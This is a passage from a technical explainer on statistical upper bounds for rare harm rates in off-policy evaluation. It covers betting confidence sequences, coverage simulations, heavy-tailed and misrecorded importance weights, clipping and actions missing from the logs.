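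Ryu and colleagues also proved how quickly their lower bound approaches the true mean. Ville's inequality guarantees coverage for any permitted stakes, including stakes of zero, but it doesn't guarantee a useful bound. According to them, earlier betting bounds for off-policy evaluation had no proven rate of convergence.

Spreading wealth over a fixed set of stakes can be wasteful when events are rare, because an even grid then puts most of its weight far from the best stake, as *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) notes. That paper uses a confidence sequence to compare forecasts of extreme outcomes, and it tunes the stakes on an initial segment of data, which cannot then count towards the result. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how the bets should change when data collection must end after a fixed number of observations.

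### MOPE

A sceptic could choose each stake by finding the pair that would have earned the most on all earlier entries. This works well but is slow, because the analyst would have to store the whole log and solve a new optimization problem for each entry and each candidate value v.

Karampatziakis and colleagues developed a faster algorithm called MOPE, for Martingale Off-Policy Evaluation. It makes three simplifications.

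First, no entry may cost the sceptic more than half of the current wealth. With this limit, every factor 1 + x has x ≥ −1/2, and

ln(1 + x) ≥ x − 0.77x²

The right-hand side is quadratic, so the analyst can compute a lower bound on the log wealth from a few running totals and discard the log entries.

Second, all candidate values share the same stakes. MOPE sets these stakes to work well against the value at the current edge of the interval, which is the next one to reject.

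Third, half of the initial wealth goes to betting against low values and half to betting against high ones. Each half must therefore grow by a factor of 2/α, or 40 at 95% confidence, to reject a value on its own.

For each new entry, MOPE updates the totals, solves a quadratic equation to find the new edge of the interval, and sets the next stakes. Processing 500,000 entries this way took 32 seconds. A version with separate stakes for 200 candidate values took 10,440 seconds, and one that maximized the exact wealth took 15,882 seconds. MOPE's intervals were at least as narrow as those of the exact-wealth version, and usually only slightly wider than those with separate stakes.

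A simulation measured coverage on 1,000 sequences of 100,000 entries, each from a different distribution, with possible weights of 0, 0.5, 2 and 100. The coverage of MOPE's 95% confidence sequences approached 95% from above. A simpler version without the separate bet on w − 1 had higher coverage than necessary, so its intervals could have been narrower.

Like the empirical likelihood experiments, this one included almost no true values as low as a rare harm rate. Ville's inequality guarantees coverage at such low values, but the experiment doesn't show how tight the bound is there. For the example log, MOPE's upper bound could be no lower than about 0.0074. An operator who needs only an upper bound could put all the wealth on that side, which would lower this limit to about 0.0060.

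An analyst with a finished log can also run the algorithm once and use the final bound. Because the stakes adapt to earlier entries, this bound depends on the order of the log. To reduce that dependence, Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest shuffling the log several times and averaging the wealth, which keeps the guarantee for that one log size.

### Gated deployment

Confidence sequences let an operator hold back a new policy until the evidence supports it. The current policy keeps handling every request, and its log is used to update the bound on the new one. Karampatziakis and colleagues call this gated deployment. They compare the two policies by betting on wr − r − v, where r is the reward and v is here a candidate for the difference between the policies' average rewards. The operator switches to the new policy when the sequence rules out every value at or below zero, and discards it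 if the sequence rules out every value at or above zero.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where choosing the correct label earned a reward of 1. The new policy was right about 94% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than the logging policy. The 99% confidence sequence needed 657 logged decisions, averaged over five runs, to show that the new policy was better. An A/B test, which gives half of the requests to each policy, needed 440. The gated approach needed about 50% more data, but the new policy handled no requests during that time, compared with 220 in the A/B test.

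The comparison would be much less favourable for a rare harm and a seldom-tried action. Suppose the current policy's harm rate is known to be 0.5%, and the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the new policy's rate is lower. If no harm occurs, about 600 requests handled by the new policy would be enough. The operator would need about 60,000 requests from the example's logging policy, because only 1% of them use the relevant action. In the digit experiment, both policies probably chose the same label most of the time, so a much larger share of the log was informative.

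*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends gated deployment to policies that make a chain of decisions and to an unlimited series of replacements. Engineers train each new policy in a simulator, then use data from the deployed policy to determine whether the new one passes. An inaccurate simulator may produce poor candidates, but it doesn't affect the guarantee.

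Allowing each test a 5% error probability would add up to far more than 5% over many tests. In the simplest version of the scheme, the first test gets 1/2 of a total error budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on, with the shares summing to the whole. If the total is 5%, the upper bound after 1,000 harmless relevant entries would be 0.0037 in the first test and 0.0077 in the tenth. The full method loosens the bound less, because when a policy passes, its share of the budget goes to the next test.

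The method requires a known cap on the product of the weights along a chain of decisions. Tangri and Calliess clip any larger product to the cap, which makes the new policy look safer than it is. The average clipped weight is a partial check on this, since an average further below 1 than chance would explain means that clipping has removed some of the weight.

### Changing logging policies

The original proof assumed one fixed logging policy and independent entries, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues showed in 2022 that neither assumption is necessary. As with Mykland's dual likelihood, the logging policy can learn from its own data, because the martingale argument only requires each bet to be fair given the past.

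This covers many learning algorithms, including Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best. It doesn't cover algorithms that always take the action with the highest upper confidence bound, because they give every other action a propensity of zero.

The contexts may also depend on one another, but the target policy's harm rate must stay constant. In a simulation where a policy's average reward changed abruptly after 1,000 entries, the betting sequence no longer contained the true average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide other sequences that bound the average value to date and remain valid however the value changes. That average can understate the current harm rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1% after 90,000 of 100,000 requests, the average over all of them is only 0.19%.

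*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses one of these sequences to monitor several candidate policies on the same log, assuming that each policy's value is constant. The analyst drops a policy when the upper bound on its reward falls below another policy's lower bound, and can stop when only one remains. With high probability, this procedure never drops the best policy.

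### Betting without a known maximum weight

The stakes in the example depend on W. If W is unknown, the sceptic can bet only on safe outcomes, using the factor

1 + λ[w(1 − Y) − (1 − v)]

with λ at least 0 and below 1/(1 − v). Because w(1 − Y) is never negative, the factor stays positive however large the weights are. Karampatziakis and colleagues introduced this version, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended it to changing logging policies.

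Chance variation in the weights makes the result much looser, as with the earlier bounds through safe outcomes. For a log of planned size n, Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend stakes of about √(2 ln(1/α)/(nσ̂²)), where σ̂² is the variance estimated from earlier entries. In the example, this stake is about 0.0008. It gives an upper bound of 0.075, the same as logarithmic smoothing, compared with 0.0030 for the sceptic who knows W.

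### What truncating a harm predictor costs

A harm predictor can recover most of this loss. Let ŝ(x,a) be the predicted probability of a safe outcome, using a model fitted only to earlier data. Waudby-Smith and colleagues replace w(1 − Y) with a doubly robust version:

φ = w[(1 − Y) − min(ŝ(x,a), k/w)] + Σ_b π(b|x) min(ŝ(x,b), k/w_b)

Here w_b is the weight that action b would have had in the same context, and k is a limit the analyst chooses. The average of φ is the true safe rate, 1 − θ, even if the predictions are inaccurate. Truncating the predictions keeps φ at or above −k. The sceptic can therefore avoid debt without knowing W, by keeping the stake below 1/(1 − v + k).

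With k = 0, the predictor has no effect. A larger k lets the predictor remove more of the noise but forces the sceptic to make smaller bets. In the paper's simulations, increasing k widened the intervals for small logs and narrowed them for large ones.

The choice of k matters a great deal for rare harm. Take the simplest possible predictor, which says that every action is always safe. In the example, it removes a share k/W of the variation caused by how often the logging policy chose the relevant action. With a well-chosen constant stake, the 95% upper bounds for the example log are:

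| k | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 0.038 |
| 90 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.0030 |

At k = 100, φ becomes 1 − wY, so the sceptic is again betting directly on harm. Any smaller k leaves some of the weight noise, and even a little noise can be large compared with a harm rate of 0.1%. Obtaining the bound at k = 100 also requires nearly the largest permitted stake, so one relevant harm would reduce the wealth by 99% and raise the bound to 0.0077.

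Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest several ways to choose k, and two of them work badly here. Setting k to half the guessed maximum weight would give k = 50 and a bound more than 12 times the best one. Setting it to the median of the previous weights would give k = 0, because 99% of the entries have zero weight. A third suggestion, to try several values of k and use the one that would have worked best so far, is more promising.

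For rare harm, a better starting point is the analyst's best guess at W. The guess affects the bound's width but not its coverage. With k = 200, the bound for the example log would be 0.0060.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested an untruncated predictor on the digit data, where they knew that W was 100. It greatly improved the lower bound on the reward, which becomes an upper bound on harm, but slightly worsened the upper bound on the reward.

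A predictor can also help by using the contexts of entries with no weight. In the trial where treated high-risk subjects have a weight of 1,000 and other treated subjects a weight of 5, suppose the analyst sets k = 5 and again predicts that everyone is safe. If none of the 1,000 high-risk subjects in the log received the treatment, a constant stake of 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 0.012. Logarithmic smoothing, which used only the weights and outcomes, gave 0.030 for the same log. The predictor also uses the contexts of the untreated subjects, which show that the high-risk group makes up just 1% of the total. Even if everyone in that group were harmed, this would add only about one percentage point to the harm rate.

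## When the stated confidence level holds in practice

A nominal 95% upper bound can fall below the true harm rate in far more than 5% of logs. This happens if the method relies on an approximation that is poor for rare harm, or if the log violates an assumption that even an exact bound needs. Simulation can measure the error from an approximation, but it usually can't detect violated assumptions because the simulated logs satisfy them by design.

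### Testing coverage by simulation

To test a bound, a researcher chooses a logging policy, a target policy and a true harm rate, simulates thousands of logs, and computes the bound from each one. The measured coverage is the proportion of bounds above the true rate. For a bound with 95% coverage, the standard error of this proportion is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 logs and 0.07 points with 100,000.

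Averaging coverage over many problems can hide serious failures, which was a weakness of the 2020 experiments on empirical likelihood. For example, the normal bound fails when the harm rate is below 1%. But with 1,000 relevant entries per log and harm rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its average coverage would still be nearly 95%, because only 1% of the rates would be that low.

A test meant for safety decisions should report coverage separately at several harm rates near the one the operator would tolerate, because coverage can change abruptly between neighbouring rates.

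### Coverage and the expected number of relevant harms

When harm is rare and every relevant harm has the same weight, the number of relevant harms in a log closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of observing exactly k is

e^(−m) m^k / k!

An upper bound on the harm rate is then W/n times an upper bound on m, and its coverage depends only on m.

For k relevant harms, the three 95% upper bounds on m are:

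- normal: k + 1.645√k
- likelihood ratio, which is empirical likelihood with the chi-squared cutoff: the largest m for which m − k − k ln(m/k) is at most 1.35, or simply 1.35 when k is zero
- exact: the m at which k or fewer harms would occur 5% of the time

Suppose m, the expected number of harms in the log, is 5. The normal bound is 4.3 when the log contains two harms and 5.8 when it contains three, so it reaches 5 only if the log contains at least three, which happens 88% of the time. The likelihood-ratio bound is already 5.3 with two harms, so its coverage is 96%.

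The table shows the coverage at several values of m. The last two columns give the lowest coverage at that value of m or any higher one.

| Expected relevant harms | Normal | Likelihood ratio | Exact | Lowest from here up, normal | Lowest from here up, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 100% | 100% | 39% | 74% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 74% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 100% | 74% | 86% |
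| 3 | 80% | 95% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 83% | 90% |
| 10 | 93% | 93% | 97% | 87% | 92% |

The lowest coverage figures matter because nobody knows m exactly. At m = 10, the normal bound's coverage is 93%, but at m = 10.1 it is 88%, because observing six relevant harms no longer gives a bound as high as m. Even around m = 100, its coverage can be as low as 93%. The exact bound's coverage never drops below 95%.

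The analyst can't reliably tell from the observed count which row applies. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that inferring the expected count from the observed one is circular. Someone who sees 30 events and concludes that about 30 were expected is already assuming that the count is close to its average, which is the kind of approximation in question. The problem is worse with small counts. If the analyst observes one relevant harm, the expected number could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 4.7, using exact limits with a 5% error on each side.

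### Simulations of rare events

Bai and Lam simulated an event with a probability of one in a million and compared five two-sided 95% intervals. There are no importance weights in their problem, so it corresponds to the simplest case here, in which every relevant entry has the same weight. The coverage was:

| Expected events | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff | Berry–Esseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
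| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 99.7% | 100% |

The article's text gives the normal interval's coverage at five expected events as 85.8%, but its table lists 87.0%. The table is correct, because the interval contains the true value when the observed count is from 3 to 11, which has a Poisson probability of 87.0%. The article also gives the number of repetitions as both 1,000 and 100,000. The larger number fits the coverage figures, which are reported to five decimal places.

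Almost all of the normal interval's errors are in the dangerous direction, understating the harm rate. With five expected events, its upper limit falls below the true rate 12.5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%, while its lower limit is above the true rate only about 0.5% of the time.

The Chernoff interval comes from an exponential bound on the probability that a count is far from its mean. The Berry–Esseen interval uses the normal approximation but adds a bound on the approximation's error. Both have proven coverage, but Bai and Lam advise against using them in practice because they are wider than the exact interval. They derived the two intervals mainly to study how far the normal interval is from a valid one.

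The Wilson interval works much better than the normal one because it tests each candidate rate using the standard error that would apply if that rate were true, so the standard error isn't zero when the log contains no harm. For the example log, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 1.645²/1,000, or 0.0027, compared with 0.0030 for the exact bound. If the harm count is Poisson, the Wilson bound's coverage never falls below about 93%. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the confidence level must be guaranteed and Wilson's otherwise.

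Another simulation continued the experiment until a chosen number of events had occurred. Stopping after five events gave the normal interval 95.7% coverage, since the count could no longer be zero. But by a Poisson calculation, the upper limit is still too low about 4.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. This plan would also be slow for the example's operator, whose log would need about 500,000 requests to collect five relevant harms at a true harm rate of 0.1%.

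### Unequal weights in a vehicle test

*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) reports simulations based on a problem at Waymo, a self-driving car company. Software flags possible driving errors in the company's records, and human reviewers confirm or reject a random sample of them in several stages. Each confirmed event gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being sampled at every stage. This is the same idea as inverse-propensity weighting, with selection for review in place of the logging policy's choice.

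The comparison used 90% intervals, so each limit had a nominal error of 5%. In the rare-event simulation, 11 true events were expected, but at the lowest review rate reviewers would confirm fewer than one on average. The coverage of the normal and bootstrap intervals fell to about 60%. Intervals based on the gamma distribution had 97% coverage but were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. With 58 expected events, the bootstrap intervals still covered the true rate only 82% of the time at low review rates.

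The gamma method's upper limit allows for one additional event with the largest possible weight. If w_M is that weight's contribution to the estimated rate, the limit is a quantile of the gamma distribution with

mean = θ̂ + w_M and variance = Σᵢ cᵢ² + w_M²

where cᵢ is the contribution of each confirmed event. If all the weights are equal, this is the exact Poisson bound, so it gives 0.0030 for the example log. In the trial with weights of 1,000 for treated high-risk subjects and 5 for other treated subjects, a log with 20 harms of weight 5 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.031, well above the true rate of 0.002.

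In 100,000 further scenarios with varying event rates and review rates, only the gamma intervals were reliable throughout. Simulations support their reliability for unequal weights, but it remains unproven. Random rounding, which does have a proof, gives a similar bound of 0.030 for the trial.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Weights are heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but still account for much of the total. A log can then look well behaved just because the largest weights are missing. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) prove in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that studying the log more carefully can't solve this problem.

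Their result concerns the average of n independent values with standard deviation σ. They define g as the largest number for which values within

σ √( n g / ln(1/α) )

of the mean account for at least a share g of the variance. The product ng is the effective sample size for building an interval. If g is close to 1, moderate values account for most of the variance, and a sample will show it. If g is close to 0, most of the variance comes from values so rare that the sample may not contain them. The best possible interval has a width proportional to σ√(ln(1/α)/(ng)), but to construct it, the analyst must already know a lower limit on g.

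The proof compares two distributions that are identical except that one includes a rare component, with probability ln(1/α)/n, that shifts its mean. At 95% confidence this probability is about 3/n, as in the rule of three. With n = 200 it is 1.5%, so a sample contains about three observations from the rare component on average. About 5% of samples contain none, and these samples can't reveal which distribution they came from. An interval that is valid for the distribution with the rare component must therefore be wide even when the data come from the one without it.

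In the example, at a true harm rate of 0.1%, wY is 100 for about one request in 100,000 and 0 for the rest, so σ is 0.32. Even with g = 1, the range in the definition extends only 58 from the mean, so it excludes the harms. The zeros account for 0.001% of the variance, so the effective sample size is 1, whereas the usual formula, which uses only the weights, gives 1,000. At a harm rate slightly above 0.3%, the range reaches 100, g jumps to 1, and the effective sample size becomes 100,000. The analyst would need to know whether the harm rate is above 0.3% to know which figure applies.

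The exact bound avoids this difficulty because it uses the maximum weight W, which depends on the policies and not on the outcomes. Hammouda and colleagues cite a 1956 result by Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage, which implies that without such a limit, if the values could follow any distribution with finite variance, every method that gives finite intervals has a worst-case coverage of zero.

In the 2026 simulations, intervals based on Student's t-distribution had too little coverage when g was small. The new intervals kept their nominal coverage even when g was 0.1, below the lower limit of 0.25 that the researchers had supplied. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage when the supplied limit is wrong.

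*Post-stratified importance sampling* (Yao and Tikhonov, 2026) compared the coverage of several importance-sampling intervals for an ordinary mean, estimated from 10,000 weighted draws in a 32-dimensional problem. All the methods had roughly nominal coverage when the weights had moderate tails. When the weights had infinite variance, the usual self-normalized intervals contained the true mean far less often than their stated confidence level, as did intervals from Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted curve.

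Their own method stayed close to the nominal level. It combines a model of how the outcome depends on the weight with a distribution fitted to the weights, so it can allow for weights larger than any in the sample. However, its intervals are Bayesian, and Yao and Tikhonov say these may not have nominal coverage. Rare harm would be a much harder test, because a log with one or two relevant harms would give the model little basis for estimating how dangerous the missing, heavily weighted cases are. The method also assumes weights that vary continuously, so the published version doesn't apply to the example, where every weight is 0 or 100.

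*Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (Harrison, 2010) gives a correction with guaranteed coverage for a related problem. In one example, 95% intervals for a regression coefficient were built from 10, 50 and 100 weighted draws. The ordinary intervals had coverage of 27%, 78% and 88%, while the corrected ones had 99%, 98% and 97%. The correction adds the original data set to the sample as one more observation, with its own importance weight. This works because the original data come from the target distribution if the hypothesis being tested is true. An operator who has never run the target policy has no observation from the target distribution to add.

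### Wrong propensities

The discussion so far assumes that the recorded propensities are correct. They may be wrong because of a software error, or because the real choice depended on something missing from the log. For example, staff may have overridden the logging policy on requests that looked dangerous.

Suppose the example's log records a propensity of 1% for every request, but the true propensity was 0.5% in half of the contexts and 1.5% in the other half, and all the harm occurs in the lower-propensity half. The log still contains about 1,000 relevant entries, but about 250 of them come from that half instead of 500. If the true harm rate is just above the exact bound of 0.0030, the expected number of relevant harms in the log is about 1.5 instead of 3. The chance of seeing none is then 22%, over four times the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

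Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, limit such errors by assuming that the true odds of each action differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor Γ. If ĥ is the recorded propensity, the true weight must lie between

π(a|x) [1 + (1/ĥ − 1)/Γ] and π(a|x) [1 + Γ(1/ĥ − 1)]

For a recorded propensity of 1% and Γ = 2, the weight can range from 50.5 to 199. The original guarantee covers the loss in a single future case, but the upper weights also give a valid bound on the average harm rate. In the example, replacing the weight of 100 with 199 raises the bound from 0.0030 to 0.0060.

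Γ is hard to choose because an analyst can't tell from the log how much the unrecorded information mattered. Ek and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with increasing values of Γ until the result is no longer informative. In the example, if the operator tolerates a harm rate of 0.5%, the bound stays below that limit until Γ is about 1.7. The operator can then consider whether an error of that size is plausible.

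### What the average weight can detect

A common check on the propensities is whether the weights average about 1. In the example's setting, where the variance of the weights is 99, the standard deviation of the average over 100,000 entries is

√(99/100,000) ≈ 0.03

An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off if the average fell below about 0.94 or rose above 1.06. The alarm would easily detect a propensity that is wrong by a factor of 2 in every context. But it would miss the error in the previous example, because propensities that are too high in half the contexts and too low in the other half still give an average of 1. Checking each half separately would show averages of about 0.5 and 1.5, but the analyst would have to know where to divide the contexts.

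Small missing groups are also hard to detect. If the logging policy never took the relevant action for the group described earlier, which made up 1% of requests and was always harmed, the average weight would fall by only a third of a standard deviation. The alarm would need about 4 million requests to detect this gap even half the time, and about 400 million for a gap of 0.1%.

Harrison gives an example in which a large sample, a stable estimate and a normal-looking average weight are all misleading. Harrison estimated the probability that a random table of zeros and ones would have a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. With 20 million weighted draws, the estimate settled at 0.068 with a standard error of 0.013, and the effective sample size based on the weights was about 988. The true probability was 0.107. The estimates with and without self-normalization imply an average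 weight of about 0.97, which is only about one standard deviation below 1 given how much the weights varied.

### Drift and late harm reports

A bound also becomes unreliable if conditions change after the logging period. If only the mix of requests changes, and no type of request becomes more than R times as common, the target policy's harm rate can rise by at most a factor of R. The operator can therefore keep the bound valid by multiplying it by R. In the trial, if the proportion of high-risk subjects tripled from 1% to 3%, the harm rate would double from 0.2% to 0.4%, which is within the allowed factor of 3.

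This correction doesn't help if the action itself becomes more dangerous, for instance because users find a new way to misuse a product. The analyst can drop the older entries, but this loosens the bound. The last 20,000 requests in the example contain about 200 relevant entries, and with no harm among them, the exact bound is 0.015 instead of 0.0030. Even then, the analyst must assume that the risk won't change after deployment.

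Harm reports may also arrive after the analysis. If only 60% of harms have been reported so far, a harm rate just above 0.0030 would produce 1.8 reported relevant harms on average instead of 3. The exact bound would then be too low in 17% of logs. Dividing the bound by 0.6 fixes this and gives 0.0050, provided that at least 60% of every kind of harm has been reported. The analyst could instead leave out recent requests whose outcomes may still be unknown, but this would make the log smaller.

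*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* deals with an easier kind of delay. Waymo samples events for review at random, so the analyst knows how many unreviewed events each confirmed one represents. The method assumes that the software flags every true event and the final reviewers make no mistakes. Injured patients or defrauded customers don't report harm at random, and some never report it. An analyst who assumes that 60% of harms have been reported therefore needs evidence for that figure from outside the log.

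These corrections multiply. If the odds of the logged actions could be off by a factor of 2, some requests could become three times as common, and only 60% of harms have been reported, the upper bound for the example log rises from 0.0030 to about 0.030. Raising the confidence level would not protect against any of these errors.

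## Actions the logs seldom or never contain

The example's logging policy took the relevant action in 1% of requests, whatever the context. Real logging policies vary more with context. A hospital may give a drug to very few patients with kidney disease and to no pregnant patients. If the logging policy seldom takes an action, the upper bound is loose but tightens as the log grows. If it never takes the action, the bound eventually stops tightening, because the log contains no information about the action's risk.

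Under the 3W/n rule, the bound widens quickly as an action becomes rarer. If 100,000 requests contain no relevant harm, the 95% upper bound is 0.0030 at a propensity of 1%, 0.030 at 0.1% and 0.30 at 0.01%. Below a propensity of about 0.003%, the bound exceeds 1, and the log is no more useful than one without the action. A log a thousand times as long would lower the bound at that propensity to about 0.001.

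### Never-logged actions

Suppose the target policy always takes the example's action, but in 2% of contexts the logging policy never took it. The log again has 100,000 requests and no relevant harm. The harm rate is the sum of two contributions:

θ = θ_logged + θ_missing

The log still gives an upper bound of 0.0030 on θ_logged. The contribution of the missing contexts, θ_missing, is 0 if the action never causes harm there and 0.02 if it always does.

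The log can't narrow this range because the logging policy never takes the action in the missing contexts. With everything else held fixed, any given log is equally probable whether the action is always harmless in those contexts or always harmful. If it is always harmful, θ is at least 0.02, so a method with 95% coverage can return a bound below 0.02 in at most 5% of logs. The same limit must then apply if the action is harmless there, because the logs have the same distribution. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general version of this result. More data from the same policy does not help. The analyst needs either an assumption that links the missing cases to the logged ones, or new data from a policy that sometimes takes the missing actions.

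Without either, the best available upper bound is 0.0030 + 0.02 = 0.023. A log ten times as long would lower it only to 0.0203. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data determine a range instead of a single value. The economist Charles Manski published worst-case ranges of this type in 1990.

An analyst may not notice the gap, because the usual direct bound, computed from wY, would still be 0.0030, and the usual check on the average weight would probably not reveal it. A safer check is to add up, across the logged contexts, the probability that the target policy takes an action whose propensity is zero.

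Some earlier methods for choosing among policies gave a candidate policy an estimated value of minus infinity if the log contained even one context where the logging policy could not have taken the candidate's action. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) assume the worst outcome only in those contexts and use the data from all the others. Their method covers many measures of risk besides the average, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

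### Comparing two policies

The missing information matters less if the operator only wants to know whether a new policy is safer than a baseline. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, shows that when both policies take the same unlogged action, its unknown risk cancels out of the difference. For a harm rate, the width of the remaining range is

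Eₓ Σ |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)|, summed over the unlogged actions

where π₀ is the baseline.

This suggests changing the new policy to take the baseline's action wherever the two disagree and either choice is unlogged. Li tested this on public tasks in which a program must choose the right software tool or abstain, scoring each choice from −1 to 1. In five runs with unlogged actions, the range for the difference between a learned policy and the baseline was 0.13 wide on average. Making the policy abstain whenever it lacked data widened the range to 0.21, because it then disagreed with the baseline in more cases. Taking the baseline's action reduced the width to zero in all five runs.

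Sampling error remains even when the width is zero, and none of Li's 15 runs on these tasks certified an improvement. The fallback also keeps whatever risks the baseline has. If the baseline is the logging policy, the logs can in principle contain every action the modified policy takes, so the analyst can bound its harm rate as well as the difference from the baseline's. But the modified policy differs slightly from the one its designers wanted to deploy.

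### Clipping

In a finite log, it may be better to treat a very rare action as if it were missing. Bottou and colleagues do this by choosing a limit R and discarding every entry whose weight reaches it:

w̄ = w if w < R, and 0 otherwise

The average of w̄Y is the harm from the target policy's well-explored actions. By the same cancellation as in the weighting identity, the average of w̄ is the probability that the target policy takes one of these actions. It takes a poorly explored action with the remaining probability, 1 − E[w̄], and each such request can cause at most one harm. Therefore

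E[w̄Y] ≤ θ ≤ E[w̄Y] + 1 − E[w̄]

This holds even without overlap, because never-logged actions count as poorly explored. Replacing the averages with estimates from the log gives the upper bound

U = (1/n) Σᵢ w̄ᵢYᵢ + ε + 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ w̄ᵢ + ξ

where ε and ξ are empirical-Bernstein margins for the two estimates, with R in place of W.

Bottou and colleagues report the two sources of uncertainty separately, with an inner interval for what the poorly explored actions could add and an outer interval for sampling noise. The operator should collect more data in the same way if the outer interval is wide, and change the logging policy if the inner one is. In the Bing experiment, 95% of the random factors applied to the advertising threshold were between 0.52 and 1.74, and the inner intervals widened sharply for hypothetical thresholds outside the explored range.

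The choice of R trades one source of uncertainty against the other. Suppose the target policy always takes one action, and the logging policy took it with these probabilities:

| Share of requests | Propensity | Weight | Relevant entries expected in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 5 | 18,000 |
| 9% | 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 | none | 0 |

If the log contains no relevant harm, the allowance for noise is given by the 3W/n rule, where W is the largest weight kept. The allowance for poor exploration is the share of requests in the discarded groups, which the analyst can calculate from the logged contexts.

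| Weights kept | Noise | Poor exploration | 95% upper bound | Bottou and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | 0.00015 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.12 |
| up to 100 | 0.0030 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.064 |
| up to 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.25 |

The middle choice is best for this log. Keeping the weights of 1,000 would add 3 percentage points of noise to learn about 0.9% of requests, so it is better to assume all those requests end in harm. With 10 million requests, the noise would be a hundred times smaller, and keeping every weight would give the lowest bound, 0.0013. No log from this policy could bring the bound below 0.001.

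The published formula gives looser bounds mainly because it estimates the poorly explored share from the random weights instead of counting it from the contexts.

In practice, Bottou and colleagues set R to the fifth largest weight in the log, although they note that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. Their rule would work badly here because the fifth largest weight would almost certainly be 100, and the rule discards weights equal to R, which would leave only the weights of 5. The operator can instead calculate a table like the one above before looking at any outcomes.

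Clipping is dangerous if the analyst leaves out the allowance for poor exploration. If the analyst kept only the weights of 5, the upper bound would appear to be 0.00015, even though the log contains almost no information about 1% of the requests.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses the same two-part structure to compare treatments, but sets the threshold on the propensity instead of the weight. The bounds are informative when the poorly explored group is small compared with the treatment effect in everyone else. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) derives a similar bound for agents that plan with a learned model. This bound adds the probability of entering a poorly covered situation to a term for the model's error elsewhere, and Suwandi proves that neither term can be removed.

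### Assumptions that narrow the gap

Suppose the operator in the earlier example, where the log is missing 2% of contexts, tolerates a harm rate of 0.5%. The logged contexts account for up to 0.30%, which leaves 0.20% for the missing ones. The operator can therefore certify the policy only with good reason to believe that the action causes harm in at most 10% of requests in the missing contexts (0.002/0.02).

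One possible reason is that similar contexts should carry similar risks. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action's average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between contexts. For harm, the risk in a missing context x is then at most

min over logged contexts x′ of [ q̂(x′) + L · d(x, x′) ]

and never more than 1. Here q̂ is the estimated risk and d is a distance that the analyst defines. They prove that with enough data, this gives the narrowest range the assumption allows.

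They tested the method on data from Yahoo's front page, where the system had chosen the featured article at random. They removed entries to imitate a logging policy that never showed weaker articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then evaluated policies that did show these articles to some of those users. Between 4% and 17% of visits lacked overlap. With L = 1, the method's intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case intervals. A fitted model used alone overestimated the click rates, but for larger values of L the method's intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the random data.

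These intervals do not have 95% coverage, because they account for missing contexts but not sampling noise. In a second test, on a public classification dataset, Khan and colleagues counted an interval as correct if it came within 0.01 of the true value. With L = 3, 65% of intervals were correct in samples of 1,000 and 97% in samples of 10,000. Even the worst-case intervals, which don't assume smoothness, were correct only 75% of the time in the smaller samples. The researchers describe constructing valid confidence intervals for this method as an open problem.

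Choosing L is even harder, because the data can show that L is too small for the logged contexts but not for the missing ones, where the risk may change much faster. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend finding the largest L at which the policy still meets its target and then judging whether that value is plausible. When harm is rare, the logged data help little with this judgement. The estimated risk is close to zero everywhere, so almost any L fits, including one far too small for a drug that is dangerous only in pregnancy.

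The method also depends on the contexts closest to the gap, where the log often has few entries. If the 30 nearest relevant entries are all harmless, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk there is 9.5%, which leaves only 0.5 percentage points of the 10% allowance to add for distance.

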